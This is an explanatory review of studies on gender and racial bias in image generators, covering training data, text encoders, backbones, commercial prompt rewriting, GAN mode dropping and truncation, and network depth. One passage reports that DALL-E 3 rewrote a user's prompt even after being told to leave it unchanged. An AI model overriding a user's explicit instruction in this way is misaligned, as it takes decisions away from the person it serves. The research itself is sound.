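Few researchers have repeated the comparison with Stable Diffusion's own training images, and how those images are selected matters each time. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) selected them by how well the picture, rather than the caption, matched the prompt. The generated images were more skewed than the selected training images on average, but the results varied widely, and the skew shrank for some occupations. The paper could not trace the difference to any one component. Roos and colleagues studied how sampler settings affect images of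 lawyers, but did not estimate a training baseline because of the mismatch between captions and prompts. They measured only how the bias changed between settings.

In a much larger study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M. This collection is smaller than the one used to train Stable Diffusion, but its content is probably similar. For each of several thousand words, mostly social roles and occupations, they compared the share of women in LAION-400M images captioned with the word to the share in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. In a straight-line fit, the LAION-400M shares explained 64% of the variation in version 1.1's output and 63% in version 1.4's.

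This is strong evidence that the data shape the output, but it doesn't measure amplification. If a generator doubled every departure from an even split, turning 60% women into 70% and 40% into 30%, a straight line would still predict its output perfectly from the training data. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the share of men in the images had a correlation of 0.87 with real-world labour statistics, even though the models exaggerated the imbalances in those statistics.

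The unexplained third in the LAION-400M study is equally hard to interpret. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that it may come from amplification by the model or from indirect associations in the data, such as a role word that often appears beside a more gendered word. Their baseline also includes captions that state gender, so it has the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues tried to remove.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* that Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification at only one setting of the guidance scale, which is part of the sampler. They divide a generator's total bias into the bias at a reference setting and the change that guidance adds. Across five settings in FLUX.2, a newer generator, the share of women varied by an average of 15.9 points for the 33 occupations they tested. Some of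 the remaining amplification in Stable Diffusion could therefore come from guidance. However, Kim and colleagues measured bias as distance from an even split, and they assumed, without checking against training images, that an unguided model follows its data.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, tested that assumption in a simpler setting, without prompts or guidance. They trained diffusion models without captions, which ruled out any caption mismatch. The training images came from CelebA, the celebrity faces that Leino and colleagues had used, and DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. Each model generated 10,000 images per test, and the same classifier labelled the generated images and real images held back from training.

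For clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses or being male, the smallest average shifts in share were 0.71 points for CelebA and 0.98 for DeepFashion. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as looking young, they were 3.25 and 4.73 points. The score ignores direction, so these shifts away from the data are not necessarily amplification.

Much of the difference between the two kinds of attribute comes from the classifier's dividing line. Suppose faces have a "youth" score that follows a normal distribution, with the line between young and old at the average. If the generator raises every score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share labelled young rises from 50% to 54%. If the scores form two well-separated clusters, the same change moves almost no faces across the line. A shift of a few percentage points in a graded attribute can therefore reflect a very slight change in the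 images.

Model design still made a difference. BigGAN, a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, departed considerably further from the CelebA proportions than the large diffusion model did, although their image quality scores were similar. A smaller diffusion model also departed further than the large one. Unlike the comparison of two Stable Diffusion versions, these comparisons test different architectures on the same training data. However, they cover only two narrow collections and leave out the text encoder.

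## How different image generators read the same prompt

Early versions of Stable Diffusion encode prompts with CLIP, while some newer generators use a full language model. If encoders of different designs learn different amounts of bias from the same data, the choice of encoder is one way architecture affects the output.

### Convolutional networks and transformers as encoders

In *Biased Attention*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) compared four convolutional networks with four vision transformers. They took networks that could already recognise everyday objects and trained them further to sort photographs from Google's image search into four occupations: CEO, engineer, nurse and school teacher. In one training set, half the people in each occupation were women. In the other, 90% of the CEOs and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. They trained each network five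 times on each set, then tested the resulting 80 classifiers on the same 1,200 photographs, split evenly by gender.

The first of the study's two metrics, accuracy difference, is the gap in test accuracy between the two kinds of training:

$$\Delta = |A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{skewed}}|$$

A network that ignored gender would be about equally accurate after either kind of training. The gap in accuracy averaged 0.11 for the convolutional networks and 0.17 for the transformers, which is 54% more. As a share of accuracy after balanced training, the gap was 17% for the convolutional networks and 38% for the transformers, which is 123% more.

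The second comparison makes the convolutional networks look better than they should, because the transformers were worse at the task even after balanced training. The published figures imply that the transformers were right only 42–48% of the time, against 54–74% for the convolutional networks (guessing would give 25%). The two groups' gaps also overlap, since ResNet152, a convolutional network, had a gap of 0.18, larger than those of two of the four transformers.

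The second metric, the image-image association score, is computed from the network's internal features instead of its outputs. It is the average similarity of an occupation's photographs to photographs of men, minus their average similarity to photographs of women. The occupation photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, so a neutral network should score near zero. The absolute scores, summed over the four occupations, were 0.46 for the convolutional networks and 0.97 for the transformers after skewed training, and 0.21 and 0.58 after balanced training.

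Mandal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to attention, which covers a wider area of the image and may help a transformer detect clues to gender in clothing and surroundings as well as in the face. They note that the transformers with larger patches, which capture more of the image at once, had larger accuracy gaps, and that ResNet152 covers a wider area than the other convolutional networks.

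Mandal and colleagues tested this explanation by blacking out the faces, which leaves the clothing and surroundings in view and should favour the transformers if the explanation is right. The results were mixed. After skewed training the transformers scored higher (0.74 against 0.60), but after balanced training the convolutional networks scored much higher (0.79 against 0.44). They write that they are not sure why.

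The training is a bigger problem, because in the final stage the researchers let every layer of the transformers change but only the last two blocks of the convolutional networks. The transformers could adapt more of their weights to the skewed photographs, and the experiment can't separate that advantage from the effect of attention.

The contrast was weaker in CLIP, which can use either a convolutional or a transformer image encoder. Mandal and colleagues used two of each kind to match photographs of men and women to occupations from a list of 100. They measured the share of answers that went to the three most common occupations, which for women included "beautician", "housekeeper" and "midwife". For photographs of women, this share was 52.5% with convolutional encoders and about 59% with transformers. For men, the difference was about one percentage point. One of the convolutional encoders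 (56%) also gave more concentrated answers than one of the transformers (54%). The researchers suggest that efforts to reduce bias in CLIP may have weakened the effect.

Even a large difference between image encoders would affect Stable Diffusion only indirectly, because it processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. Ghate and colleagues found that training data predicted the bias in CLIP models and architecture did not. They also measured the effect of how developers select that data. Some developers use a neural network to pick the image-caption pairs that will make CLIP most accurate. Models trained on data filtered this way had association scores 0.61 standard deviations higher than models trained on CC12M, a collection whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word for "person". Two encoders with the same design can therefore give a generator quite different associations.

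### From the encoded prompt to the finished picture

A year later, in *Generated Bias*, the same team (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) tried to separate the bias in an encoded prompt from the bias that enters afterwards. They studied Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which both use CLIP to encode prompts. They had each system generate 20 images of each of 28 subjects, such as an engineer, a gymnast or a person using a hair drier.

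The researchers then used CLIP as a measuring instrument. The text score, TT, is how much closer a subject's name lies to words for men than to words for women in CLIP's representation. The image score, II, is the same comparison between pictures of the subject and pictures of men and women made by the same generator. They define "diffusion bias" as the difference in size between the two:

$$\delta = \big|\,|II| - |TT|\,\big|$$

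Their second measure, bias amplification, is a ratio. Its numerator adds two mixed scores, one comparing the prompt with pictures of men and women (ITP) and one comparing the generated pictures with gendered words (IT):

$$\alpha = \left|\frac{ITP + IT}{2\,TT}\right|$$

Diffusion bias averaged 0.03 in both systems. Amplification averaged 5.74 in DALL-E 2 and 6.47 in Stable Diffusion 2, with reported spreads of 3.47 and 3.79, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Mandal and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion 2 is more prone to gender bias and that architecture can play a role, since the two systems share CLIP and still differ. Their differences on individual subjects go in both directions. On a combined score where negative numbers mean closer to women, Stable Diffusion 2 had −0.14 for beauticians and −0.06 for secretaries, while DALL-E 2 had −0.10 for both.

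The ratio is also unstable. It was about 26 for gymnasts in both systems but only 2.9 for a person using a make-up kit in Stable Diffusion 2, even though that subject had the largest diffusion bias in the study. When CLIP's text score is close to zero, dividing by it produces a very large amplification from a modest skew in the pictures. This probably inflates the study's most striking contrast, an average amplification of 10 for subjects associated with women in DALL-E 2 against 1.5 for subjects associated with men. Diffusion bias involves no division and was also higher for the subjects associated with women (0.05 against 0.01), so some of the contrast may be real. But diffusion bias is also an imperfect measure, because similarities between pictures and similarities between words may not be on the same scale.

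The audit establishes that the name of a system's encoder is a poor guide to its output. Both systems have the same text score, so any difference between them comes from the pictures. One plausible architectural cause is that DALL-E 2, unlike Stable Diffusion, uses a transformer-based model to convert the encoded text into an encoded image before generating the picture. The systems also differ in training data and tuning, and their encoders may differ too, since "CLIP" refers to a family of models with different weights.

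*LightFair* (2025) found bias in Stable Diffusion's encoded prompts and more bias in the resulting images. Adjusting the text encoder to reduce its bias also made the images less biased, so at least some of the bias in that system passes through the encoder. The result doesn't show whether the encoder acquired this bias from its design or from its data.

### How one adjective moves six generators

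Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, gave six generators identical prompts for portraits of hospital staff. Each prompt named one of five jobs and either had no adjective or described the portrait as "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". Each generator produced 100 pictures for each prompt, 15,000 in all, and the researchers classified the people in them by hand as men or women. The models' weights are public, so the team could run the models locally and rule out hidden changes to the prompt.

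All 3,000 generated nurses were women. For the other jobs, the models differed in the percentage of men they produced without an adjective and in how much an adjective changed it. The table gives this percentage with no adjective, with "corporate" and with "beautiful", in that order. The backbone is the network that removes the noise.

| Model | Text encoders | Backbone | Men among surgeons (%) | Men among paramedics (%) |
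|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also handles images | Transformer | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 67 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL and ByT5 | Transformer | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 99, 100 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | Two CLIP encoders, T5 and the language model Llama 3.1 | Transformer | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 66 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | Transformer | 17, 67, 5 | 4, 37, 0 |
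| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Transformer | 98, 99, 75 | 79, 94, 21 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | Two CLIP encoders | U-Net | 100, 94, 90 | 82, 72, 20 |

T5 and ByT5 are text models that, unlike CLIP, learned from text alone. (The published counts for "corporate" paramedics in Stable Diffusion 3.5 add up to 110 pictures, so the 94% may be too high.)

Qwen-Image hardly responded to the adjectives. Whatever the wording, all the surgeons and hospital directors it drew were men, as were at least 99% of the cardiologists. In FLUX.1-dev, the share of men among surgeons ranged from 5% to 67% depending on the adjective. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of men among hospital directors fell from 99% to 50% when the prompt specified a "beautiful" portrait.

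Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" favours men and "beautiful" favours women. The claim about "beautiful" is well supported, since the word never raised the share of men in any model or job. The effect of "corporate" differed between models. It raised the share of men for all four jobs that varied in FLUX.1-dev, but lowered it for the same four jobs in SDXL. In HiDream, it cut the share of men among hospital directors from 72% to 25%.

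Qwen-Image seems rigid partly because changes in its output are measured in percentage points. Suppose adding a word to the prompt multiplies the odds of a picture showing a woman rather than a man by ten. A model that would otherwise show men in 50% of pictures now shows them in 9%, but one that would otherwise show men in 99.9% still shows them in 99%. The second change would be hard to detect in a sample of 100 pictures.

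Adding "beautiful" to the prompt for a paramedic reduced the number of men in Qwen-Image's pictures from 100 in 100 to 67. A result of 100 in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 97%, and a fall from 97% to 67% divides the odds of drawing a man by 16. The same word divided them by 14 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and by 18 in SDXL. For paramedics, Qwen-Image was therefore about as sensitive to the adjective as the models with the largest swings, but it started from a far more extreme skew. For surgeons and directors, its share of men stayed at 100%, so its sensitivity cannot be estimated from these data.

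The two models that rely on Qwen2.5-VL were the most rigid, the three that use only CLIP, or only CLIP and T5, changed their output most, and HiDream, which combines both types of encoder, fell in between. But six models from five developers are a small sample for attributing these differences to the encoders, and models with similar parts can behave very differently. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both combine CLIP and T5 with a transformer backbone, yet when the prompt had no adjective, men made up 17% of one model's surgeons and 98% of the other's.

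The models' results don't group by backbone type either. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes FLUX.1-dev's backbone as a multimodal diffusion transformer, which processes text and image together through attention. Qwen-Image has the same type of backbone, but the two models are at opposite ends of the table. SDXL, the only model with a U-Net backbone, behaved much like Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

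Comparing successive versions of one model family removes some of the differences between developers. *Newer Is Not Fairer* made this comparison for 20 occupations, with five prompt wordings each. Every version generated 100 images per occupation, using the same random seeds, number of denoising steps, image size and guidance scale. Software labelled the apparent gender of each person, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on 48 of 50 images.

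The two middle columns show how far the share of women in the pictures fell below women's share of the US workforce. The last column shows the average standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings.

| Version | Men in all pictures | Shortfall of women, all occupations (points) | Shortfall, ten female-dominated occupations (points) | Variation between wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
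| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 9.6 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 12.0 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 12.0 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 13.3 |

Social workers had one of the largest gaps. They are 82% female in the US data but were 22% female in version 2.1's images, a shortfall of 60 points (the paper gives 62). In version 3 Medium, 55% of the social workers were women, but 98% of the pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

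The paper also reports that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. That finding is weak, because each wording produced only 20 pictures. In samples of that size, chance alone gives the share of men a standard deviation of 11 percentage points if the true share is 50%, and 7 points if it is 90%. The reported variation is not much larger than this sampling noise, and a less skewed model will show more noise even if its sensitivity is the same.

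Two of the changes between versions offer evidence about architecture. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 have very similar U-Nets, but the developers switched to a different CLIP text encoder. The overall share of men stayed the same to within 0.3 points, which suggests that the switch had little net effect, although shifts in individual occupations may have cancelled out. Between SDXL and version 3 Medium, the developers replaced the U-Net with a transformer and added T5 to the encoders. The share of men fell by 11 points, although it should have risen if transformers amplified bias more than convolutional networks, as *Biased Attention* found for classifiers.

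Neither step is a clean test, because the training data also changed. All four versions produced images 512 pixels wide, but SDXL's developers designed it for 1,024, which may partly explain why its output was the most skewed.

### Commercial systems and hidden rewriting

The differences are wider still among commercial generators, where outsiders know least about the design. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* used 75 prompts, 25 each for male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed professions. Each system drew one picture per prompt. The study scores amplification relative to the workforce as

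$$\left(\frac{d_M}{d_L} - 1\right) \times 100$$

where d_M is the distance of the share of men from 50% in the pictures and d_L is the same distance in the labour statistics. It then averages the results for male-dominated and female-dominated professions.

Runway's Gen-4 exaggerated the workforce's skew most. It drew 96% men for professions that are 81% male in the US and 4% men for professions that are 17% male, which gives a score of +44%. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored +26%. Amazon's two systems reduced the skew, with Titan Image Generator scoring −14% and Nova Canvas −59%. Nova Canvas drew 64% men for the male-dominated professions and 37.5% for the female-dominated ones. Gen-4 also had the lowest overall share of men, at 47%, because its two extremes cancelled out, so a check on overall gender balance would have ranked it among the fairest systems.

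These scores are based on about 25 pictures per category, and Titan refused nine prompts, mostly for figures of authority, leaving only 16 pictures for male-dominated professions. The study's author, Juan Manuel Contreras, scored the pictures with a tool made by his own company, Aymara, though it agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140. Nova Canvas still stands out despite these limitations. Contreras thinks the most likely cause is a step outside the image model, such as software that rewrites prompts or filters the results, but he could not check this.

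In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) could see such rewriting directly because OpenAI's interface for DALL-E 3 returns the prompt the system used. When they entered "A Doctor", the system expanded it into a paragraph about a South Asian woman with a white coat and a stethoscope. When they added an instruction to leave the prompt alone, the system still rewrote it, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties. Women made up 82% of the surgeons DALL-E 3 drew, whereas men made up 98% of those SDXL drew from the same two-word prompt. DALL-E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions tested.

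Despite this difference in output, the image model inside DALL-E 3 could be as skewed as SDXL, or more so. An image model that receives the word "woman" and draws a woman is only following its prompt. A separate language model or the developers' instructions had already determined the gender.

Other hidden inputs can have a similar effect. Hammad and Sowah tested Meta's Emu through WhatsApp by asking it for pictures of a politician. With a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the pictures included a Pakistani flag, and with a Ghanaian number, the pictures had a Ghanaian flag. Meta has not confirmed that it uses phone numbers in this way. If it does, the system receives different inputs from two people who type the same sentence.

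### What changes along with the architecture

A researcher could attribute a difference between two generators to their architecture only by keeping everything else the same, which none of these comparisons does. The generators' training pictures and captions also differ, and Seshadri and colleagues showed the influence of training captions in Stable Diffusion. Hammad and Sowah write that OpenAI's secrecy about DALL-E makes it hard to tell whether data or architecture explains their results.

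Later tuning can also change a model's output without changing its design. According to Hammad and Sowah, Meta trained Emu on 1.1 billion image-text pairs and then refined it on a few thousand pictures chosen for their quality. If women made up most of the people who looked like managers in that small set, the finished model might draw more female managers than it would have after training on the original data alone.

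Running a model locally removes hidden prompt rewriting, but sampler settings can still differ between models. Vandewiele and colleagues set the guidance scale at 1.0 for FLUX.1-dev and HiDream, 2.5 for Qwen-Image, 4.0 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 8.0 for SDXL. Stronger guidance could change how much a word like "beautiful" affects the image. Using one value for every model would not fully solve the problem, because the same value can affect models differently.

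Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, show that changing only one part of a generator gives much firmer evidence than comparing whole generators. They first compared eight generators, four of which use a language model to process the prompt. They scored the pictures for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, with 0 for an even mix and 1 for complete uniformity. The generators with language models scored higher on average, and Qwen-Image scored highest. This fits its rigidity in the hospital portraits, but the ranking depends partly on which AI model judges the pictures. With GPT-4o as judge, FLUX.1-Kontext, which has no language model, scored 0.886, above the 0.859 of SANA 1.5, which has one.

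The researchers then tested whether the skew came from the system prompt, a built-in instruction that tells the language model how to interpret what the user types. Removing it weakened the encoded prompts' associations with gender but hardly changed the pictures. Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA's from 0.876 to 0.867, though SANA's score for gender alone rose slightly. Because the weights stayed the same, this is a fair test of the default instruction, and it indicates that the instruction explains very little of the skew.

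Replacing the instruction lowered the overall score more than removing it did. Park and colleagues had the language model list the stereotypes a prompt might invite and write a new instruction to avoid them, which brought the score down to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and 0.790 for SANA. Using the same instruction to be fair for every prompt backfired in a smaller test, raising Qwen-Image's score from 0.859 to 0.880. The text surrounding a prompt can therefore raise or lower the score of an unchanged network, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between systems whose surrounding text is unknown.

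The equivalent test for encoders would be to train two generators on the same pictures and captions, one with CLIP as its encoder and the other with a language model, and sample from both with settings tuned in the same way. This would be expensive at the scale of these systems, and the encoders' own training data would still differ. Researchers have run smaller controlled tests of architecture by varying the depth of networks that generate faces.

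## How face generators lose minority groups

Face generators were losing minority groups before diffusion models became common. Many earlier systems were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, give the original objective as

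$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images x, and the second is an average over generated ones. Training adjusts D to raise the total and G to lower it. Only the second term depends on G, and it includes only images that G already produces. If G never produces an older woman, the formula doesn't penalise the omission directly. G is penalised only if D learns to give lower scores to the kinds of face that appear too often.

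### How a GAN drops rare images

Researchers call this omission mode dropping or mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar images. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) mentions two possible causes from earlier theory. One is that a discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect missing clusters. The other is that GAN training may minimise the reverse KL divergence, which penalises implausible images heavily and missing ones only mildly.

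Suppose 10% of the training faces are women and a generator draws only men. Under maximum likelihood, the criterion from the coin example, the penalty would be infinite because the model gives the photographs of women a probability of zero. Under reverse KL divergence, the penalty would be only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, it would be about 0.01, so the penalty for leaving out a group is smallest for the rarest groups.

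*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) describes a test of variety based on the birthday paradox. The smaller the random batch in which duplicates tend to appear, the fewer distinct images the generator can make. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that a batch of about 400 faces from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN trained on CelebA, had at least a 50% chance of containing a duplicate. That suggests DCGAN could make roughly 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in CelebA. In rough experiments, variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's capacity, so the discriminator's design may limit the variety of the generator's images.

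Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used software to identify the objects in generated scenes. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced convincing churches but left out many of the people, rather than drawing them badly. When three GANs were trained on the same bedroom photographs, their departure from the real mix of objects scored 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Because the data were the same, the difference must come from the networks or the way they were trained.

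The discriminator can also be sensitive to features that have little to do with whether a face looks real. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that the output of StyleGAN3's discriminator correlates strongly with colour and luminance, and found evidence that its biases do not merely reflect the training data. These findings do not establish how far the biases carry over into the generated faces.

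### Engineering professors and the average face

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, trained GANs on 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at US universities. Crowd workers judged a sample of the photographs and 150 faces from each of two generators, DCGAN and the newer ProGAN. Faces with mostly feminine features made up 20% of the photographs but 6.67% of DCGAN's output, while ProGAN showed no comparable drop. Non-white faces fell from 24% of the photographs to 1.33% of DCGAN's output and 11.33% of ProGAN's.

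The samples were small, and 1.33% is only two faces out of 150. Jain and colleagues also had Microsoft's face-analysis software label 5,000 images from each source. It labeled 16.5% of the photographs and 11.8% of DCGAN's faces as women, a much smaller drop than the crowd workers had found. ProGAN's share was only 1.7 points below that of the photographs. AdaGAN, which was designed to prevent mode collapse, had the lowest share of women at 3.9%, although the software could not assign a gender to 11.8% of its faces.

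GAN training can cause mode dropping, but does not always. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained a later GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with white people making up the rest. Each time, the share of Black faces in the generated images matched the training share within the margin of error.

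The minority disappeared when Maluleke and colleagues applied truncation, a common way to improve GAN images after training. In the version that Brock and colleagues used, the sampler redraws any random input that lies too far from zero, so individual images look better but vary less. StyleGAN instead moves each face's internal code w towards the average code w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \gamma\,(w - \bar{w})$$

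At γ = 1 nothing changes, and at γ = 0 every image is the same average face. Suppose, for illustration, that a face belongs to a minority group if one normally distributed number is at least 1.75 standard deviations above the average. This is true of 4% of faces. Setting γ to 0.5 halves each face's distance from the average, so a face must start at least 3.5 standard deviations above it to stay in the group, and only about 0.02% do.

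Black people made up 4% of a sample from FFHQ, a widely used collection of 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr. They also made up 4% of the faces StyleGAN2-ADA generated without truncation, but 0% with truncation at γ = 0.5. When the training set was 80% Black, truncation removed white faces instead. Crowd workers preferred the faces at γ = 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons, so a developer who tunes a GAN for appearance has a reason to choose the setting that removes the minority group.

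### GANs compared with diffusion models

In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) compared StyleGAN2-ADA with a small diffusion model. When they trained the diffusion model on faces that were 57.47% white and 42.53% Black, 66% of the faces it generated were white. They then trained both models on racially balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 faces. StyleGAN2-ADA stayed close to an even split at every size, while the diffusion model overrepresented white faces, most strongly with 5,000 and 10,000 training images.

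However, the diffusion models were also much worse at generating faces. When trained on 10,000 balanced images, their Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) was 97 for white faces and 89 for Black faces, compared with 18 and 17 for the GAN. The comparison is therefore between a successful GAN and a diffusion model that had not learned the task well. With the smallest training sets, the diffusion models copied some photographs more often than others, which can skew the output even when the data are balanced.

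By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' CelebA comparison found that BigGAN drifted further than the large diffusion model. Their smaller diffusion model, which had a quarter as many channels in its narrowest layer, drifted about as far as BigGAN by the end of training. A network's size and training can evidently matter as much as whether it is a GAN.

### The argument that depth amplifies bias

In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) studied the depth of a diffusion model's denoising network. They argue that a model with too much bias in the statistical sense, as opposed to variance, will also exaggerate the majority in its training data.

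Their networks pass the noisy picture through encoding blocks, which turn it into increasingly abstract representations. A middle block processes the most abstract one, and later blocks rebuild the picture, using skip connections that carry finer detail past the middle. If each encoding block halves the width of its input, a picture 64 pixels wide is still 16 units wide after two blocks but only one unit wide after six, when a single set of numbers has to represent the whole face.

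Hakemi and colleagues describe denoising as moving downhill through a landscape in which every possible image is a point. A point's height, called its energy, is low where images resemble the training data. Random noise starts high up, and each denoising step moves it lower until it settles in a valley, or local minimum. In a rugged landscape, each valley corresponds to one training image or a few similar ones, which the model tends to reproduce. According to the theory, more abstract representations smooth the landscape, merging neighbouring valleys into wider, shallower ones. A merged valley that combines six images of women and four of men will then almost always produce a woman.

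This idea is based on the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example by a vote among the k most similar training examples. With k = 1, the single nearest example determines the label. If the vote includes all of CelebA, where 58.32% of the people are women, the label is always "woman". Hakemi and colleagues treat greater depth as equivalent to a larger k.

They illustrate the effect with a grid of minima from two classes, which they repeatedly average in two-by-two squares. An even split stays roughly even, but a majority grows with each round. If the classes are scattered at random, each square takes its more common class and ties are split evenly, a 70% majority becomes 78% after one round, 88% after two and 96% after three.

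In this illustration, the amplification comes from the vote. Hakemi and colleagues also give a softer version of the nearest-neighbour rule, in which every training example x_i contributes its label y_i with a weight that depends on its distance from the query q:

$$\hat{y}(q) = \sum_i w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|q-x_i\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\|q-x_j\|^2/\tau}}$$

When τ is very large, all the weights are equal, and for CelebA the rule gives 58.32% "woman" and 41.68% "man". A generator that drew faces at those rates would reproduce the gender split in its data. As with guessing coin tosses, the skew grows only if something turns the percentages into a single answer. The analogy doesn't explain why a diffusion model would do that.

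The grid result also depends on the classes being well mixed. If one class occupied the left half and the other the right, averaging would change almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that few CelebA faces lie near their classifier's dividing line between men and women. If the denoising landscape is similar, most valleys have neighbours of the same gender, and merging them should barely change the proportions of men and women.

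The formal steps have gaps too. Hakemi and colleagues write the descent as

$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla E(x)$$

and say that τ here plays the same role as k. But in this equation τ only sets the speed. Doubling it makes the descent take twice as long, along the same path to the same valley.

Their first lemma is that abstraction makes the landscape smoother. It defines abstraction as a contraction, a map that brings points closer together, and gives each point in the contracted space the energy of the point it came from. The energy x² with the contraction z = x/2 is a counterexample. In terms of z, the energy is (2z)² = 4z², which is four times as sharply curved, because squeezing a valley into less space makes its sides steeper. A map that merged different images might produce a smoother landscape, but it would have no inverse, and the lemma's definition requires one.

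According to the second lemma, the lowest point of a merged valley will very probably belong to the majority class, but the lemma's stated assumptions do not guarantee this. If two shallow minima belong to women and a much deeper one belongs to a man, the lowest point belongs to the man, even though women are the majority. The conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that the minima are equally deep and the merged minimum lies near their average.

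Other research questions the picture of separate valleys. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* reports that, at moderate to high noise, a trained diffusion model behaves largely as if its data followed a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training images. The landscape of a normal distribution has only one valley, but it does not necessarily favour the majority. If each woman in CelebA is represented by 1 and each man by −1, the average is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.99. A generator that learned only a normal distribution with those values, with results above zero counted as women, would draw women 56.7% of the time, slightly less than their 58.32% share of the data. The finer structure that appears at low noise could still change this result.

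### Testing depth on digits and faces

The experimental results could hold even if the theory is wrong. Hakemi and colleagues first trained models on handwritten sixes and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Sixes made up 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the training images, and the networks had two to six encoding blocks. When 90% of the images were sixes, the two-block model nearly matched that proportion, while deeper models produced too few nines. Results for the other proportions were consistent with this.

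A deeper network usually has more parameters, so the number of parameters could be the cause rather than the depth. To check this, the researchers enlarged the two-block network until it had almost as many parameters as the six-block one. Its output remained similar to the small two-block network's.

They then trained models on CelebA and generated 10,000 faces. Men make up 41.68% of the training images. The table also includes the amplification score used for Stable Diffusion and diversity measured by LPIPS, which is how different pairs of images look.

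| Encoding blocks | Men in the output | Amplification (points) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% | 1.35 | 22.91 |
| 2, enlarged | 40.85% | 0.83 | 23.26 |
| 3 | 39.18% | 2.50 | 23.17 |
| 4 | 37.22% | 4.46 | 25.65 |
| 5 | 30.36% | 11.32 | 28.03 |
| 6 | 28.85% | 12.83 | 29.12 |

If each share comes from 10,000 faces, its standard error is about half a percentage point. The difference between two and three blocks could be chance, but the drop at five and six blocks is too large to be chance. More than half of the decline occurs between four and five blocks. The models received no prompts, so differences between prompts and captions cannot explain the decline. The enlarged two-block network shows that extra parameters alone did not cause it either. These results are more direct evidence for an effect of architecture than any of the comparisons between commercial image generators.

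The results give only one figure for each depth, so they don't show how much the share of men would vary if the researchers retrained the same network. Zhang and colleagues trained their own CelebA model from three random starting points and found that the shares generally converged to the same values. This makes it less likely that the 12-point difference is due to chance, though they used a different network.

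Unequal training is a more serious alternative explanation. A six-block network may need more training than a two-block one, and generators can learn smaller groups late. Perera and Patel found that poorly trained diffusion models can overproduce a majority by more than eight points. Hakemi and colleagues report diversity and gender shares but not image quality, which would help show whether the deeper networks had learned as well as the shallow ones. If the deeper networks produced more distorted faces, gender-labelling errors could also affect the count.

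Depth also lets a convolutional network relate distant parts of the picture, such as the hair, jaw and clothing. That might affect the gender balance even if no valleys merge. Testing a deeper network that kept its internal representation at full size would help separate the two explanations.

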